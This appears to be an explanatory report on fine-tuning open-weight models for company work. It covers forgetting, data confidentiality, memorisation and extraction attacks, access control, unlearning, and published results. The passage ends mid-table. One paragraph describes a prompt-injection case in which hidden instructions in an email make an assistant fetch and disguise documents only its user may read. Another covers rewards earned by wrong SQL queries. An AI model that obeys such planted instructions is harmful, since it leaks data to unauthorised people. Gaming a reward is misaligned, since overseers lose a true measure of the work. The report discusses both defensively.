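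Even the most knowledgeable version got more than half the questions wrong. A larger model would probably do better, but a good search of the same documents seems a more sensible way to answer most such questions. The search can also show the user where an answer came from. Training is more useful for teaching the model what to search for and what to do with the results. Harvey has experimented with a model that stores a law firm's knowledge partly in its weights and partly in written notes, and still searches the files.

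### Why RL tends to forget less than SFT

Researchers call this loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting, though in large models it is usually gradual and easy to miss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying both methods with dozens of settings on each task, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. With RL, the model improved at the new task and kept nearly all its old abilities, whereas SFT could reach similar scores only at the loss of many of them. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of old abilities.

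They attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. There are many good ways to write a contract review, and the base model already uses some of them sometimes. RL makes the good reviews among the model's own attempts more common, while SFT trains the model to use the lawyer's wording even where its own was fine.

The team measured the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ. The divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot elsewhere. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images and 71% in the language models. A company can calculate the divergence without testing every old ability, so it can use it as an early warning of forgetting.

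If forgetting depends on the distance, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its examples stay close to what the base model would have written. In the toy experiment, SFT on the closest possible set of correct answers caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from a model trained with RL caused about as much as RL. This suggests that the manufacturer could have the base model draft several reviews of each contract, ask the lawyer to choose the best and correct it lightly, and train on the corrected reviews.

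Thinking Machines Lab has evidence that this would reduce forgetting but not prevent it. The lab used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers, which in theory should have changed nothing. The model still got worse at following instructions, probably because each small batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour and the errors build up.

The language models in *RL's Razor* had only 3 billion parameters, but Thomson Reuters reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with a model more than a hundred times larger. DPO and RL did less damage to that model's other abilities than the other methods the company used to change it. RL can still teach a model bad habits if the reward is badly designed.

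### Checking what the model has lost, and deploying it

A company can detect forgetting only if it tests skills it didn't train. Thomson Reuters ran a broad set of tests after each training stage and compared every version with the base model. To keep this affordable, it used only 10–15% of the questions in each public benchmark, chosen to cover different skills. It saved other tests for the final evaluation. The finished model was slightly worse than the base model at coding, a skill the company had not tried to improve.

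The manufacturer needs a much smaller set of tests. It might check whether the model can still summarise a letter, follow a requested format, answer in a supplier's language and refuse a dangerous request. If any of these abilities has got worse, the company can add general examples to the training data, merge in some of the original weights, or use the original model as a teacher. If the model will only label clauses, the company may reasonably decide that a little forgetting doesn't matter.

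The model should be used in the same harness in which it was trained. Cursor ran a copy of its production system during RL so that the model trained with the tools its users would have. Thomson Reuters had to compromise by training a single agent to do long research tasks, although its research system uses several agents together. It therefore tested the trained model in that system before relying on the improvement.

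LoRA makes deployment easier because its added matrices, called adapters, can share one copy of the base model. The manufacturer could run one adapter for supplier contracts and another for customer complaints on one set of machines. Each adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on, so the company has to retrain its adapters when it changes base models. It can reuse the test set, the examples and the graders, but it should check that the new model doesn't get high scores from the graders in some new way without doing the task well.

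## Whether training an open model keeps the data confidential

A company that trains an open model no longer has to send its documents to OpenAI or Anthropic. But it often sends them to another outside firm for the training, and the trained model may repeat parts of them to its users.

### Where the training data goes

Bridgewater trained its model on Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines Lab, so its experts' labels went through that service. Harvey worked with more outside companies. It trained its legal model, Tenet, on Fireworks' platform and developed three more specialised systems with Baseten, Applied Compute and Engram. Mercor, which recruits professionals to create training data, helped build the training examples.

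Some of these firms' terms require customers to trust them as much as a lab's terms do. Thinking Machines Lab keeps customers' content for as long as it needs to provide the service, and its standard terms set no fixed limit. It lists OpenAI as a subcontractor for software that screens text for harmful content. A company that chose Tinker to keep its documents away from OpenAI should ask what text goes through that software.

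The standard terms also bar customers from uploading health information, financial information and other legally protected data. For most claims, the terms limit Thinking Machines Lab's liability to the fees from the past 12 months, or $100 if that is more. If the manufacturer paid $5,000 for training and an ordinary security failure exposed its contracts, the manufacturer could recover at most $5,000. Large customers can negotiate an agreement that overrides these terms, and Bridgewater may well have done so.

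Fireworks lets customers choose how much to hand over. According to Fireworks' *Secure Training*, a customer can upload its dataset, let Fireworks read it from the customer's own cloud storage, or use the Training API, as Harvey did. With the Training API, the customer converts its text into tokens on its own machines and sends them in batches, which Fireworks processes without storing them as a dataset. This is better than leaving a file on someone else's server, but it doesn't hide the text, because tokens are numbers that stand for pieces of text and the mapping for an open-weight model is public.

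A company can also train in its own cloud account. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that Bedrock keeps no training data after a tuning job ends, although AWS does store the tuned model. On SageMaker, AWS's more general training service, customers can cut the training software off from the internet, as *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* explains. A faulty or malicious program then can't send the data out over the internet.

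| Service | What the provider keeps | How it gets deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker, standard terms | Customer content, for as long as the service needs it | The customer asks in writing |
| Fireworks, uploaded dataset | The dataset, plus checkpoints and logs for 30 days | The customer deletes the dataset and can ask for earlier deletion of the rest |
| Fireworks, Training API | Checkpoints and logs, for 30 days | Automatically, or earlier on request |
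| Bedrock, custom model | The tuned model | The customer deletes it |
| Anthropic's best models, by default | Prompts and outputs, for 30 days | Automatically, unless flagged |
| OpenAI with zero data retention | No prompts or outputs, with exceptions | Nothing to delete |

Under its written terms, a managed training service doesn't always keep less data than a frontier lab, and it also receives the company's best examples in bulk. The advantage comes after training, if the manufacturer downloads its model and runs it in-house. Nobody outside then sees its lawyers' daily questions and corrections, which Nadella considers the most revealing material.

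### Whose data the known cases used

The companies behind the best-known successes avoided training on clients' secrets, so their results provide little evidence about doing so. Harvey used no customer data in any of its post-training. It trained Tenet on about 1,750 legal tasks made from synthetic, public and expert-written material. It used invented client files even to train its model for searching a law firm's past work.

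Thomson Reuters also says, "We do not train Thomson on customer data." It trained the model largely on legal and tax material that it publishes, much of which subscribers can already read. If the model repeated a paragraph from a legal commentary, Thomson Reuters might lose a little business, but it wouldn't have disclosed a client's confidential information.

Bridgewater comes closest to training on secrets, since it sells its investors' judgement. It reported results only for data it could make public, but says it sees similar patterns on its other internal tasks. The secrets were its own, though, so a law firm that risks its clients' secrets by training on their files can't cite any of these three companies as a precedent.

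### What the weights remember

Training can leave exact passages in a model's weights, which researchers call memorisation. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce such a passage. AWS warns its customers that "fine-tuned models can replay some of the fine tuning data". A model can also reveal confidential facts without copying any text. If it has learned from the manufacturer's contracts that one supplier always gets 60 days to pay, it can reveal this in words that appear in none of them.

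*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) measured how often two small open models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, could be made to output phone numbers from their training data. The researchers used LoRA to train the models on emails from the energy company Enron, 2,000 of which contained a target phone number. They then gave each model the text that came before a number and checked whether it continued with the right digits. When the email had appeared once in the training data, one model completed 33.5% of the numbers correctly and the other 44.8%. When the email had appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

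Some of those numbers may not have come from the fine-tuning. The Enron emails are public, so the base models could already have been trained on them, and people repeat their phone numbers in many emails. In *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) avoided this problem by planting 100 invented emails with random reference and account numbers, which no model could predict. They repeated each email between 3 and 100 times and updated all the weights of their main model, which had 1 billion parameters.

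The models were tested after compression, which many companies use to save memory. Compression to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 levels within a small block. With one popular method, the model reproduced 5.3% of the planted records. With two others, which run sample text through the model to decide how to round, it reproduced none. The sample text seems to shift the rounding errors into the parts of the model that predict rare strings, such as account numbers. A company can easily choose its compression method, but it should still test the compressed model.

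LoRA may also help, depending on what the person trying to extract the data already knows. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) had tuned models write 1,000 texts from an empty prompt. When each document appeared 20 times in the training data, more than half the texts from a fully fine-tuned model paraphrased that data, while LoRA models copied almost nothing. But the Enron researchers also used LoRA, and they got high extraction rates by giving the model the preceding text. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that a model trained with LoRA still memorised identification numbers over 20 passes through the data.

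Employees often know how a company document begins. The manufacturer's buyers have all seen its standard contract, so any of them could type the opening of the payment clause, add a supplier's name and see what the model writes next. The tests that supplied an opening are therefore more relevant. Their rates may not carry over, because the models tested were far smaller than the one Harvey trained. In tests on text from pre-training, the Enron researchers recovered 19.8% of passages from a model with 125 million parameters and 70.6% from one with 6 billion, though the benchmark's designers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract.

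The manufacturer can test this itself by planting invented suppliers with random account numbers in the training data and asking the model about them. It should also ask about invented suppliers that were left out of the data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows why this comparison is needed, using a deliberately silly example. When researchers asked a model to repeat passages, it repeated training text and new text equally well, so reproducing the text was not evidence that the model had memorised it.

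### Knowing that a document was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering its contents. Even that can be damaging, because an outsider who confirmed that a law firm's model had trained on a merger agreement between two named companies would learn of the merger. The usual method checks how much probability the model assigns to the text, since a model tends to assign higher probability to text it has trained on. An attacker needs a good guess at the document and, for the strongest attacks, access to the model's probabilities, which a company can withhold from its users.

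*SOFT* (2025) reports that after full fine-tuning, some attacks can distinguish training records from other records with an AUC of 0.9. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, such an attack ranks them correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a single pass through the data caused significant leakage. Open models have a particular weakness here because their base models are public. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that attacks work better when the attacker can compare the tuned model with its base, because this separates text that became easier to predict through fine-tuning from text that was already easy to predict.

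Reinforcement learning (RL) leaves much weaker traces of the training data. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes an experiment that included 64 known maths problems among 640 training prompts. Afterwards, the model solved 17.0% of those 64 problems and 8.8% of similar problems it hadn't trained on. Training had therefore left some trace, but the usual attacks found little because RL had never trained the model to reproduce the text of a solution. On-policy distillation doesn't train on fixed answers either, but *Leaky Students* (2026) found that it reveals whether an example was in the training data, even to an attacker who sees only the text the model generates.

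RL can also make a model more likely to reveal data it memorised in earlier training. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used RL to train the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 on harmless facts that contained no personal data. The share of memorised personal details they could recover rose from 15.5% to 37.0%. They studied data from the model's original training, but the same could happen to a company that first trains a model on its documents and then uses RL to improve the model's answers. The company should test for leaks after the last stage of training, even if the model passed after the first.

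### One model for people with different permissions

A search system can check each user's permissions. If a purchasing employee at the manufacturer isn't allowed to open the acquisition papers, the search leaves them out of the text it passes to the model. A model trained on those papers holds information from them in the same weights as everything else it learned, and there is no reliable way to withhold that information from one user.

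Training the model to refuse doesn't solve this. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compared several ways of making models respect users' roles, including LoRA training, and found that models still allowed some forbidden requests and refused some legitimate ones. A filter on the output can catch an account number, but it can't determine whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to read, as Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues point out in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025).

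Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft would let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. If a company trained a model on all its files, this rule could leave nobody allowed to use it. The company therefore has to choose a group of users and a set of documents that all of them may read.

Suppose 40 of the manufacturer's staff may read 10,000 ordinary contracts, and five of them may also read 300 acquisition papers. The company could train a model for all 40 on the ordinary contracts, or a model for the five on all 10,300 documents. Bhatt and colleagues favour the model with the most pairs of users and documents. The first has 40 × 10,000 = 400,000 pairs and the second has 5 × 10,300 = 51,500, so the company would train the first. The best choice is very hard to find when thousands of permissions overlap, so their method starts with the company's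 existing access lists and tries to add more users to each. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its service for training models on a customer's documents.

The rule works, but it keeps the acquisition papers out of the training data, although they may hold the company's scarcest expertise. And if the company later restricts one of the 10,000 contracts to its senior lawyers, everyone else should lose access to the model until the company has trained a new one. With retrieval, the company would only need to change one setting.

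The managed services don't solve this for the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Data Model & Permissions* explains that Tinker sets permissions for whole projects, which contain training runs and saved models, rather than for individual documents. If a programmer forgets to specify a project, the new model goes into a default project that everyone in the organisation can use, unless an administrator has changed the settings.

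Retrieval can leak confidential data too. Bhatt and colleagues describe a case in which Alice uses an AI assistant to answer an email from Bob. Bob has hidden instructions in the email that make the assistant find documents only Alice may read and disguise their contents in the reply. The system should also have checked whether Bob was allowed to read the documents, since he would receive the reply. With retrieval, software at least has an opportunity to make that check.

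A company that cares only about confidentiality has a good reason not to train a model. It can run an open model unchanged on its own machines and let it search the files each user is allowed to see. The documents then stay on the company's machines and don't enter the model's weights. Training makes sense if it improves the work enough to justify a new way for documents to leak.

### Taking a client's data out again

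Some clients will want their data deleted when they leave. A file is easy to delete from a search index, but a document can't be deleted from a model in the same way, because training on each document slightly changes many of the same weights as training on the others. Kapelinski and Kreutz also point out that a model could infringe people's rights under European and Brazilian privacy law by reproducing their personal data.

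Researchers have tried to edit models so that they forget particular data, which is called unlearning, but the forgotten data can return. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that 4-bit compression brought back supposedly forgotten content, even in models that had passed their checks before compression. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good performance and resistance to compression.

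*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains why rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can undo unlearning. In a model of this size, unlearning may change each weight by only about 0.000001, while the levels of a common 4-bit format are about 0.00084 apart. Nearly every weight therefore rounds to the same value it would have had without unlearning. The paper also proposes a method that changes the weights enough to survive rounding. Until such methods have a longer track record, a company should be wary of telling a client that unlearning has removed information from its model.

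AWS advises customers who have trained a model on confidential data by mistake to delete the model, remove the data and train a new one. This method is dependable, and it would be a minor nuisance for the manufacturer, which has 1,800 training clauses. Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips over two months, and a company working at that scale could hardly start again whenever a client left. A company deleting a model also has to find every copy. Tinker's customers can copy a saved model to another project, and deleting the original doesn't delete the copy. If the organisation has turned on backups, its staff can also restore a deleted model.

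### Partial remedies and their costs

A law firm could train a separate LoRA adapter for each client, load it only for lawyers on that client's work, and delete it when the client leaves. This solves most of the permissions and deletion problems if everyone on the team may see all the client's files. But each adapter learns from only one client's documents, which may be too few, and the firm can't combine lessons from all its work. *Permit* (2026) notes that the overhead of such modules grows with the number of roles, permission levels and subject areas.

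Removing names, account numbers and other identifying details before training takes little effort and is usually worthwhile. So is deleting duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorise repeated text. Neither step guarantees confidentiality. The manufacturer can replace a supplier's name with "Supplier A", but if only one supplier holds spare stock in return for 60-day terms, anyone in the industry will know who it is. With business secrets, the sensitive part is often the substance of the document, which the company can't remove without losing what it wants the model to learn.

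Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. Training is differentially private if

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, including one contract in the training data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. The usual method limits how far each record can move the weights and adds random noise to every update. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adapts this method to reinforcement learning by treating all the model's attempts at one task as a single record, so extra attempts don't weaken the guarantee.

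The noise also hides some of what the company wants the model to learn. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) warns that both LoRA and differential privacy can stop a model from acquiring useful knowledge. The guarantee also covers only one record, while a business secret may appear in many records. If the 60-day arrangement appears in 20 contracts, the limit of e¹ for one contract becomes e²⁰ for all 20, or about 485 million, which is too high to give meaningful protection. The company could compensate by setting a much smaller ε, but Bhatt and colleagues think the extra noise would make the model useless for real work.

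Training on judgements instead of documents seems more promising. Bridgewater's model learned to label articles. If the manufacturer likewise rewards its model only for matching the lawyer's decisions, the model should memorise much less of the clauses' text, because it isn't trained to reproduce it. The clauses would still pass through the training machines.

The model will still learn the lawyers' judgement, which may be the bigger secret. A supplier who could test a few hundred invented clauses on the manufacturer's model would find out the lowest liability cap its lawyers accept. The manufacturer should therefore restrict access to the model as carefully as it does to the lawyers' notes.

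Confidential computing could let the manufacturer rent training machines without letting their operator read the contracts. This goes further than the customer-held encryption keys that Fireworks offers, because Fireworks still has to decrypt the data to train on it. Confidential computing protects the data while the machines are running, but it doesn't affect what the finished model has memorized or might reveal in its output.

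## Results on narrow company tasks

Whether training is worth the risk of leaks depends on how much it improves the work. The best evidence that it helps comes from narrow tasks, in which a model makes the same kind of decision many times and the company can check the answers.

### Deciding what an investor should read

On 30 June 2026, Bridgewater published a comparison of its own trained model with frontier models on six tasks from its investors' daily work. Three are yes-or-no questions about whether an article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. In two others, the model finds where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email. In the sixth, it decides whether a research document contains analysis of a specific issue or only recurring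 material, and finds the last page of any such analysis.

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. In Bridgewater's example, its investors would skip a Financial Times article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland but read one about US stocks falling after he threatened China with new tariffs.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy with prompts that only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and changed some of the questions. For instance, the models sorted articles better once they could label a story relevant but uninteresting. A small company's stock-market listing fits that label because it is financial news but hardly matters to an investor who studies whole economies. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and software that improves prompts automatically did not raise it further. The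 best frontier model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%, short of the 80% Bridgewater's investors wanted before they would trust a system in their daily work.

Bridgewater then had its own experts recheck the non-experts' labels that differed from a first model's predictions, and trained Qwen3-235B on the resulting labels. This method saves a lot of expert time, but it probably catches careless slips better than consistent mistakes. If the non-experts always mislabelled one kind of article, the first model would learn the same mistake, and its predictions would match the wrong labels.

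| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, plain prompts | about 50% |
| Best frontier model, expert prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| After ordinary GRPO | 73.5% |
| After the full training recipe | 84.7% |
| Full recipe, but with the six tasks mixed in each batch | 72.2% |
| Full recipe, but without the CISPO loss | 74.6% |
| Full recipe, but without distillation | 72.4% |
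| Full recipe, but with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% |

The trained model got 15.3% of the answers wrong, compared with 21.8% for the best frontier model, so it made 29.8% fewer errors. It also cost 13.8 times less to run per task because it is smaller, though that figure excludes the cost of experts, engineers and training.

With ordinary GRPO, Bridgewater's model scored almost five points below a frontier model with a good prompt. It scored higher than the frontier model only after Bridgewater made three changes, each of them necessary: training on one batch from each task in turn, switching to the CISPO loss, and penalising the model for drifting away from a teacher. Updating the teacher to the model's best version so far added another three points.

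The changes seem to work only in combination. All three together added 11 points over ordinary GRPO, and removing any one lowered the result by 10 to 12.5 points. A less experienced team could easily have stopped at ordinary GRPO and wrongly concluded that prompting was better.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from an internal evaluation, and that both Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab have an interest in the result. Bridgewater also published only averages, without the number of test documents, so an outsider can't tell whether its model won on all six tasks or how much luck affected the scores. Some errors may also be less serious than others, since an answer in the boilerplate tasks that is one line off counts as wrong even though it might not matter to an investor.

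### Turning questions into database queries

Bridgewater's second study, in August, is easier to check because it uses public data and the researchers released their code. They used Tinker to train a model to turn plain-English questions, such as how many orders arrived late, into SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. Most of the researchers work at the University of Illinois. One also works at Bridgewater, which helped to fund the research.

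*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports an audit of about 2,500 training examples from BIRD, a well-known benchmark. Each example has a question, a database, some background notes and a reference query that counts as the right answer. At least 61% of the audited examples contained an error, and in 52% the reference query itself was wrong. For example, one question asked how many male users had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query looked for tweets with more than 10 likes and counted a man twice if he had posted two of them.

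Correcting the examples took a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's o3 model flagged possible errors, and about 91% of those were real, but it missed three-quarters of the errors that people found, so experts had to examine every example themselves. Other experts then checked the corrections and rejected 16% of the first attempts.

The researchers trained the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and tested it on 498 BIRD questions with corrected reference queries.

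| Version of Kimi K2.6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 81% |
| Trained on 9,500 original examples, with the improved reward | about 74% |
| Trained on 2,500 corrected examples, with the ordinary reward | 88.6% |
| Trained on 2,500 corrected examples, with the improved reward | 91.4% |
| The same model, taking the most common result of 16 attempts | 93.0% |

Training on the original examples made the model worse, because it learned the annotators' mistakes. In an experiment with uncorrected data, the model handled duplicates correctly in only five of the 30 problems that required it. With the same reward, the model scored 17 points higher when trained on corrected labels, even though the corrected set was only about a quarter as large.

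The improved reward added 2.8 points. An ordinary reward checks only whether the model's query returns the same result as the reference query, which a wrong query can do by luck. For example, one question asked for a customer's average spending per order. The model averaged the prices of single items instead, and got the right number because each of this customer's orders contained one item. In a trial run, about a third of the positive rewards went to queries that weren't equivalent to the reference. The team used a separate program to detect many of these queries and reduced their reward. They also penalised the model for failing to work through the background notes, which it had tended to ignore.

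Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports that the trained model was more accurate than two newer frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at 12–15% of their cost. Both frontier models scored in the mid-80s. The trained model costs 3.5 cents to answer a question once and 56 cents to answer it 16 times, so most companies would probably accept the slightly lower accuracy of a single attempt.

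Thinking Machines also says the model exceeds the human score of 92.96%, but the margin is only 0.01 percentage points. The test has only 498 questions, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be between 90.4% and 94.9%. The human score also comes from a different set of BIRD questions. A fairer claim is that the model is about as accurate as people on this benchmark.

The trained model also had an advantage over Fable and GPT. The researchers who corrected its training examples had helped correct the test's reference queries, so the two sets probably follow similar conventions. When they examined the model's remaining failures, they found that 69% came from ambiguous questions that it had interpreted reasonably but differently from the annotators. A high score therefore depends partly on resolving ambiguity as these annotators do, and the model had trained on 2,500 examples of that.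 A company would want a model to learn its conventions, since "sales" or "late" may have a particular meaning in its databases. But the trained model isn't necessarily better at SQL in general.

Results are much weaker on harder databases. Qwen3-235B, trained on the same corrected examples with the ordinary reward, scored 37.0% on the Spider2-SQLite benchmark. That beat the 34.8% of the best comparison system, which used GPT-5.2, but it is too low to let the model answer managers' questions unsupervised. Thinking Machines notes that real company systems can have millions of columns, far more than academic benchmarks do. The manufacturer should therefore test a model on its own databases before drawing conclusions from BIRD.

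### A programming language that isn't public

C3 AI's programmers use a proprietary language that rarely appears in frontier models' training data. Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues at the company tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 97 real programming tasks. In each task, the model had to complete an empty function from a description of what it should do, and software tested the resulting code.

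| Approach | Tasks passed | Time per response |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| Frontier agent with C3's tools | 60–61% | about 2 minutes |
| Narwhal, C3's trained model | 74% | under 1 second |

Narwhal has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics chip. Its lead over the agents is about 13 tasks out of 97, so the gap could be quite a bit larger or smaller on another set of tasks. The difference in speed is more convincing.

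The 11% is a poor measure of what retrieval can do because the software searched the documentation only once. The agents, which could look things up repeatedly and try C3's tools, passed more than five times as many tasks.

C3 trained Narwhal on its own code and then used RL, with another model grading the answers against a rubric. One round of RL on questions about the platform raised Narwhal's score on new questions from 65% to 83%. It also raised the programming test score by six to eight points, although the round included no tasks like those on the test. This suggests that the model learned something about how C3's language works instead of memorising answers. Delgoshaie and colleagues found it harder to define a correct answer than to choose a training algorithm, and their clearest rubrics produced the largest gains.

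C3 wrote the test and sells AI software and advice to other companies, so its figures need the same caution as Bridgewater's. C3 tested only the frontier models available at the time, so it would be useful to compare Narwhal with an agent that has Narwhal's tools and more recent models.

### When prompts, search or a newer model are enough

The delivery company DoorDash has to match shops' listings to products in its own catalogue. It used GPT-5.4 with web search for the difficult cases, then replaced it with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that it runs itself. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98% of the matches each model accepted were correct. Qwen found 88% of the true matches and GPT-5.4 found 92%, but Qwen cost one-seventh as much. DoorDash did no fine-tuning, but it added a few instructions to the prompt, such as telling Qwen that an empty search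 result doesn't prove a barcode is fake.

In one case, DoorDash had two listings with nearly identical names for a six-quart Dutch oven. An employee and an independent auditor had both called them the same product. The agent searched for the barcode and found that one pot was stainless steel and the other was enamelled cast iron. The model needed a search tool rather than training because the answer was already on the web, whereas a model can't use a search to find out which news stories Bridgewater's investors find interesting.

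DoorDash trained a much smaller model, with 150 million parameters, to handle the easy cases. For its training data, DoorDash replaced 40,000 human labels with 5.3 million pairs of listings on which two larger models agreed. This was reasonable because GPT-5.4 had already been more accurate than DoorDash's staff on difficult matches (96.7% against 83.0%). Bridgewater couldn't have labelled its articles this way because the frontier models were mislabelling them.

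Sometimes a company can simply wait for better models instead of training its own. Banks check customers against sanctions lists, where the same person may appear under several spellings. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested models on this kind of matching and found that their F1 scores with a prompt alone rose from 92–94% in early 2023 to 98–99% in late 2025. A bank that had trained its own matching model in 2023 might have had little advantage left two years later.

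Better prompts can also help more than Bridgewater found. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, used a program to improve the prompts for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With those prompts, the model beat Claude Opus 4.1 by about 3% on company tasks, and the method matched or beat supervised fine-tuning. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) also reports strong gains from automatic prompt improvement on most of the company tasks tested. Bridgewater may have seen no gain because its experts had already written good prompts, or because the rest of their judgement can't be put into words. Improving a prompt costs much less than training, so a company should find out which is true of its own task before training a model.

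### Whether the gain comes from openness

Bridgewater compared an open model it had trained with closed models it had only prompted. The SQL researchers and C3 did much the same, and the design is common elsewhere. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) compares small trained models with seven others, including GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which was trained for the task. These studies show that training on the right data helps, but they can't show that an open model would beat a closed one trained on the same data.

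*An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) made a fairer comparison by training both open models and OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 models to write software test cases. GPT-4.1-mini performed best. The best open model, from Mistral, only matched what the GPT-4.1 models had achieved before training. Databricks saw the same pattern with prompts. Its method improved Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 6–7%, which put them ahead again.

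An open model trained for a task doesn't always outperform closed models that weren't. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tested models on marking essays. The best trained open model did about as well as GPT-5-mini and came close to the larger closed models but didn't match them.

Bridgewater might well have got an even better model by training GPT-5.5 on its experts' labels, but OpenAI doesn't offer this. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* still lists only the much older o4-mini for RL. A company deciding what to buy is therefore choosing between a trained open model and a prompted frontier model, even though this is not an equal scientific comparison. Bridgewater gained from being able to train a strong model at all, which open weights made possible.

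A comparison with closed models that companies can still train, such as some versions of Gemini and Amazon's Nova, would be more useful, but neither Bridgewater nor C3 reported results for any. A company that wants higher accuracy and doesn't mind leaving the weights with the provider should try training one of these models before assuming it needs an open one.

### Which tasks suit training

OpenAI's guides to its fine-tuning service are still useful for choosing a task. One of these, *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, recommends looking for tasks on which experts consistently agree but frontier models struggle.

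Before training a model, the manufacturer could measure how often its lawyers agree by having a second lawyer label the 200 test clauses without seeing the first lawyer's decisions. If the two agree on only 85% of the clauses, a model that matches the first lawyer 85% of the time may already have learned all the judgment they share. Bridgewater didn't report how often its investors agree with each other, so some of its model's remaining 15.3% error rate may come from cases on which two investors would also have disagreed.

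The answers should also depend on information that isn't public. A rough test is to give the task to a capable outsider with a web browser and plenty of time. If she could find the answer, as with the Dutch ovens, a model with a search tool probably can too. Training is more promising when she would first have to work at the company for a year.

RL rewards bad reasoning when a model guesses the right answer, which will often happen if it chooses only between "accept" and "refuse". OpenAI suggests adding more categories, so the manufacturer might use "accept", "accept with a lower cap", "ask for a change" and "refuse". OpenAI also advises starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples to see whether training helps. The lawyer's 1,800 training clauses are more than enough for this trial.

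The task should come up often enough for the savings and avoided mistakes to justify the work of labelling and training. It should also be stable. If a new head of legal decides to refuse all 60-day payment terms, many of the lawyer's old decisions will become wrong training examples. The company would have to relabel the old clauses and train the model again, whereas it could change a prompt that afternoon. C3 has a similar problem whenever it changes its programming language.

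Reviewing supplier contracts meets most of these conditions if the lawyers agree. The manufacturer may still find it hard to tell whether training has worked. On 200 test clauses, a gain as large as Bridgewater's would mean only 13 more correct answers, and some of those could be due to luck. Labelling several hundred more test clauses would be worthwhile before replacing a frontier model that already does the job fairly well.

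## Results for whole fields of work: law and software

Harvey, Thomson Reuters and Cursor each trained an open-weight model for the work of a whole profession, rather than for a single task such as checking clauses. That work includes long tasks with many acceptable answers. Graders can't score such tasks by comparing a one-word answer with a label, so a model's score depends heavily on who wrote the test and how they ran it.

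### How Harvey's legal test works

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) has about 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In each, the model gets a folder of client documents and a short instruction worded like a request from a law firm partner. In one task, the model has to report which of a company's contracts could cause trouble if someone buys the company. The instruction doesn't list what the report should contain, so the model has to find the issues in the files and then write the finished document. Other models grade the document against a rubric written by experts.

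LAB's main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model meets every criterion. Fireworks, which has trained models with Harvey, gives the example of a report that catches eight of ten risks in a deal. The two it misses could still ruin the deal, so the report isn't 80% useful.

This all-pass standard makes the scores low and very sensitive to small improvements. Suppose each task has 50 criteria, about the average, and a model meets each one 95% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would pass 7.7% of the tasks (0.95⁵⁰). A model that met each criterion 97% of the time would pass 21.8%, nearly three times as many.

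### Kimi K2.6 against Claude Opus

In June 2026, Harvey and Fireworks used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 for LAB. They had the model attempt LAB tasks, kept the attempts that scored well on the rubrics, and trained it on those. Fireworks tested the fine-tuned model and several other models on 100 tasks.

| Model | Tasks fully passed | Criteria met | Cost of 100 tasks |
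|---|---|---|---|
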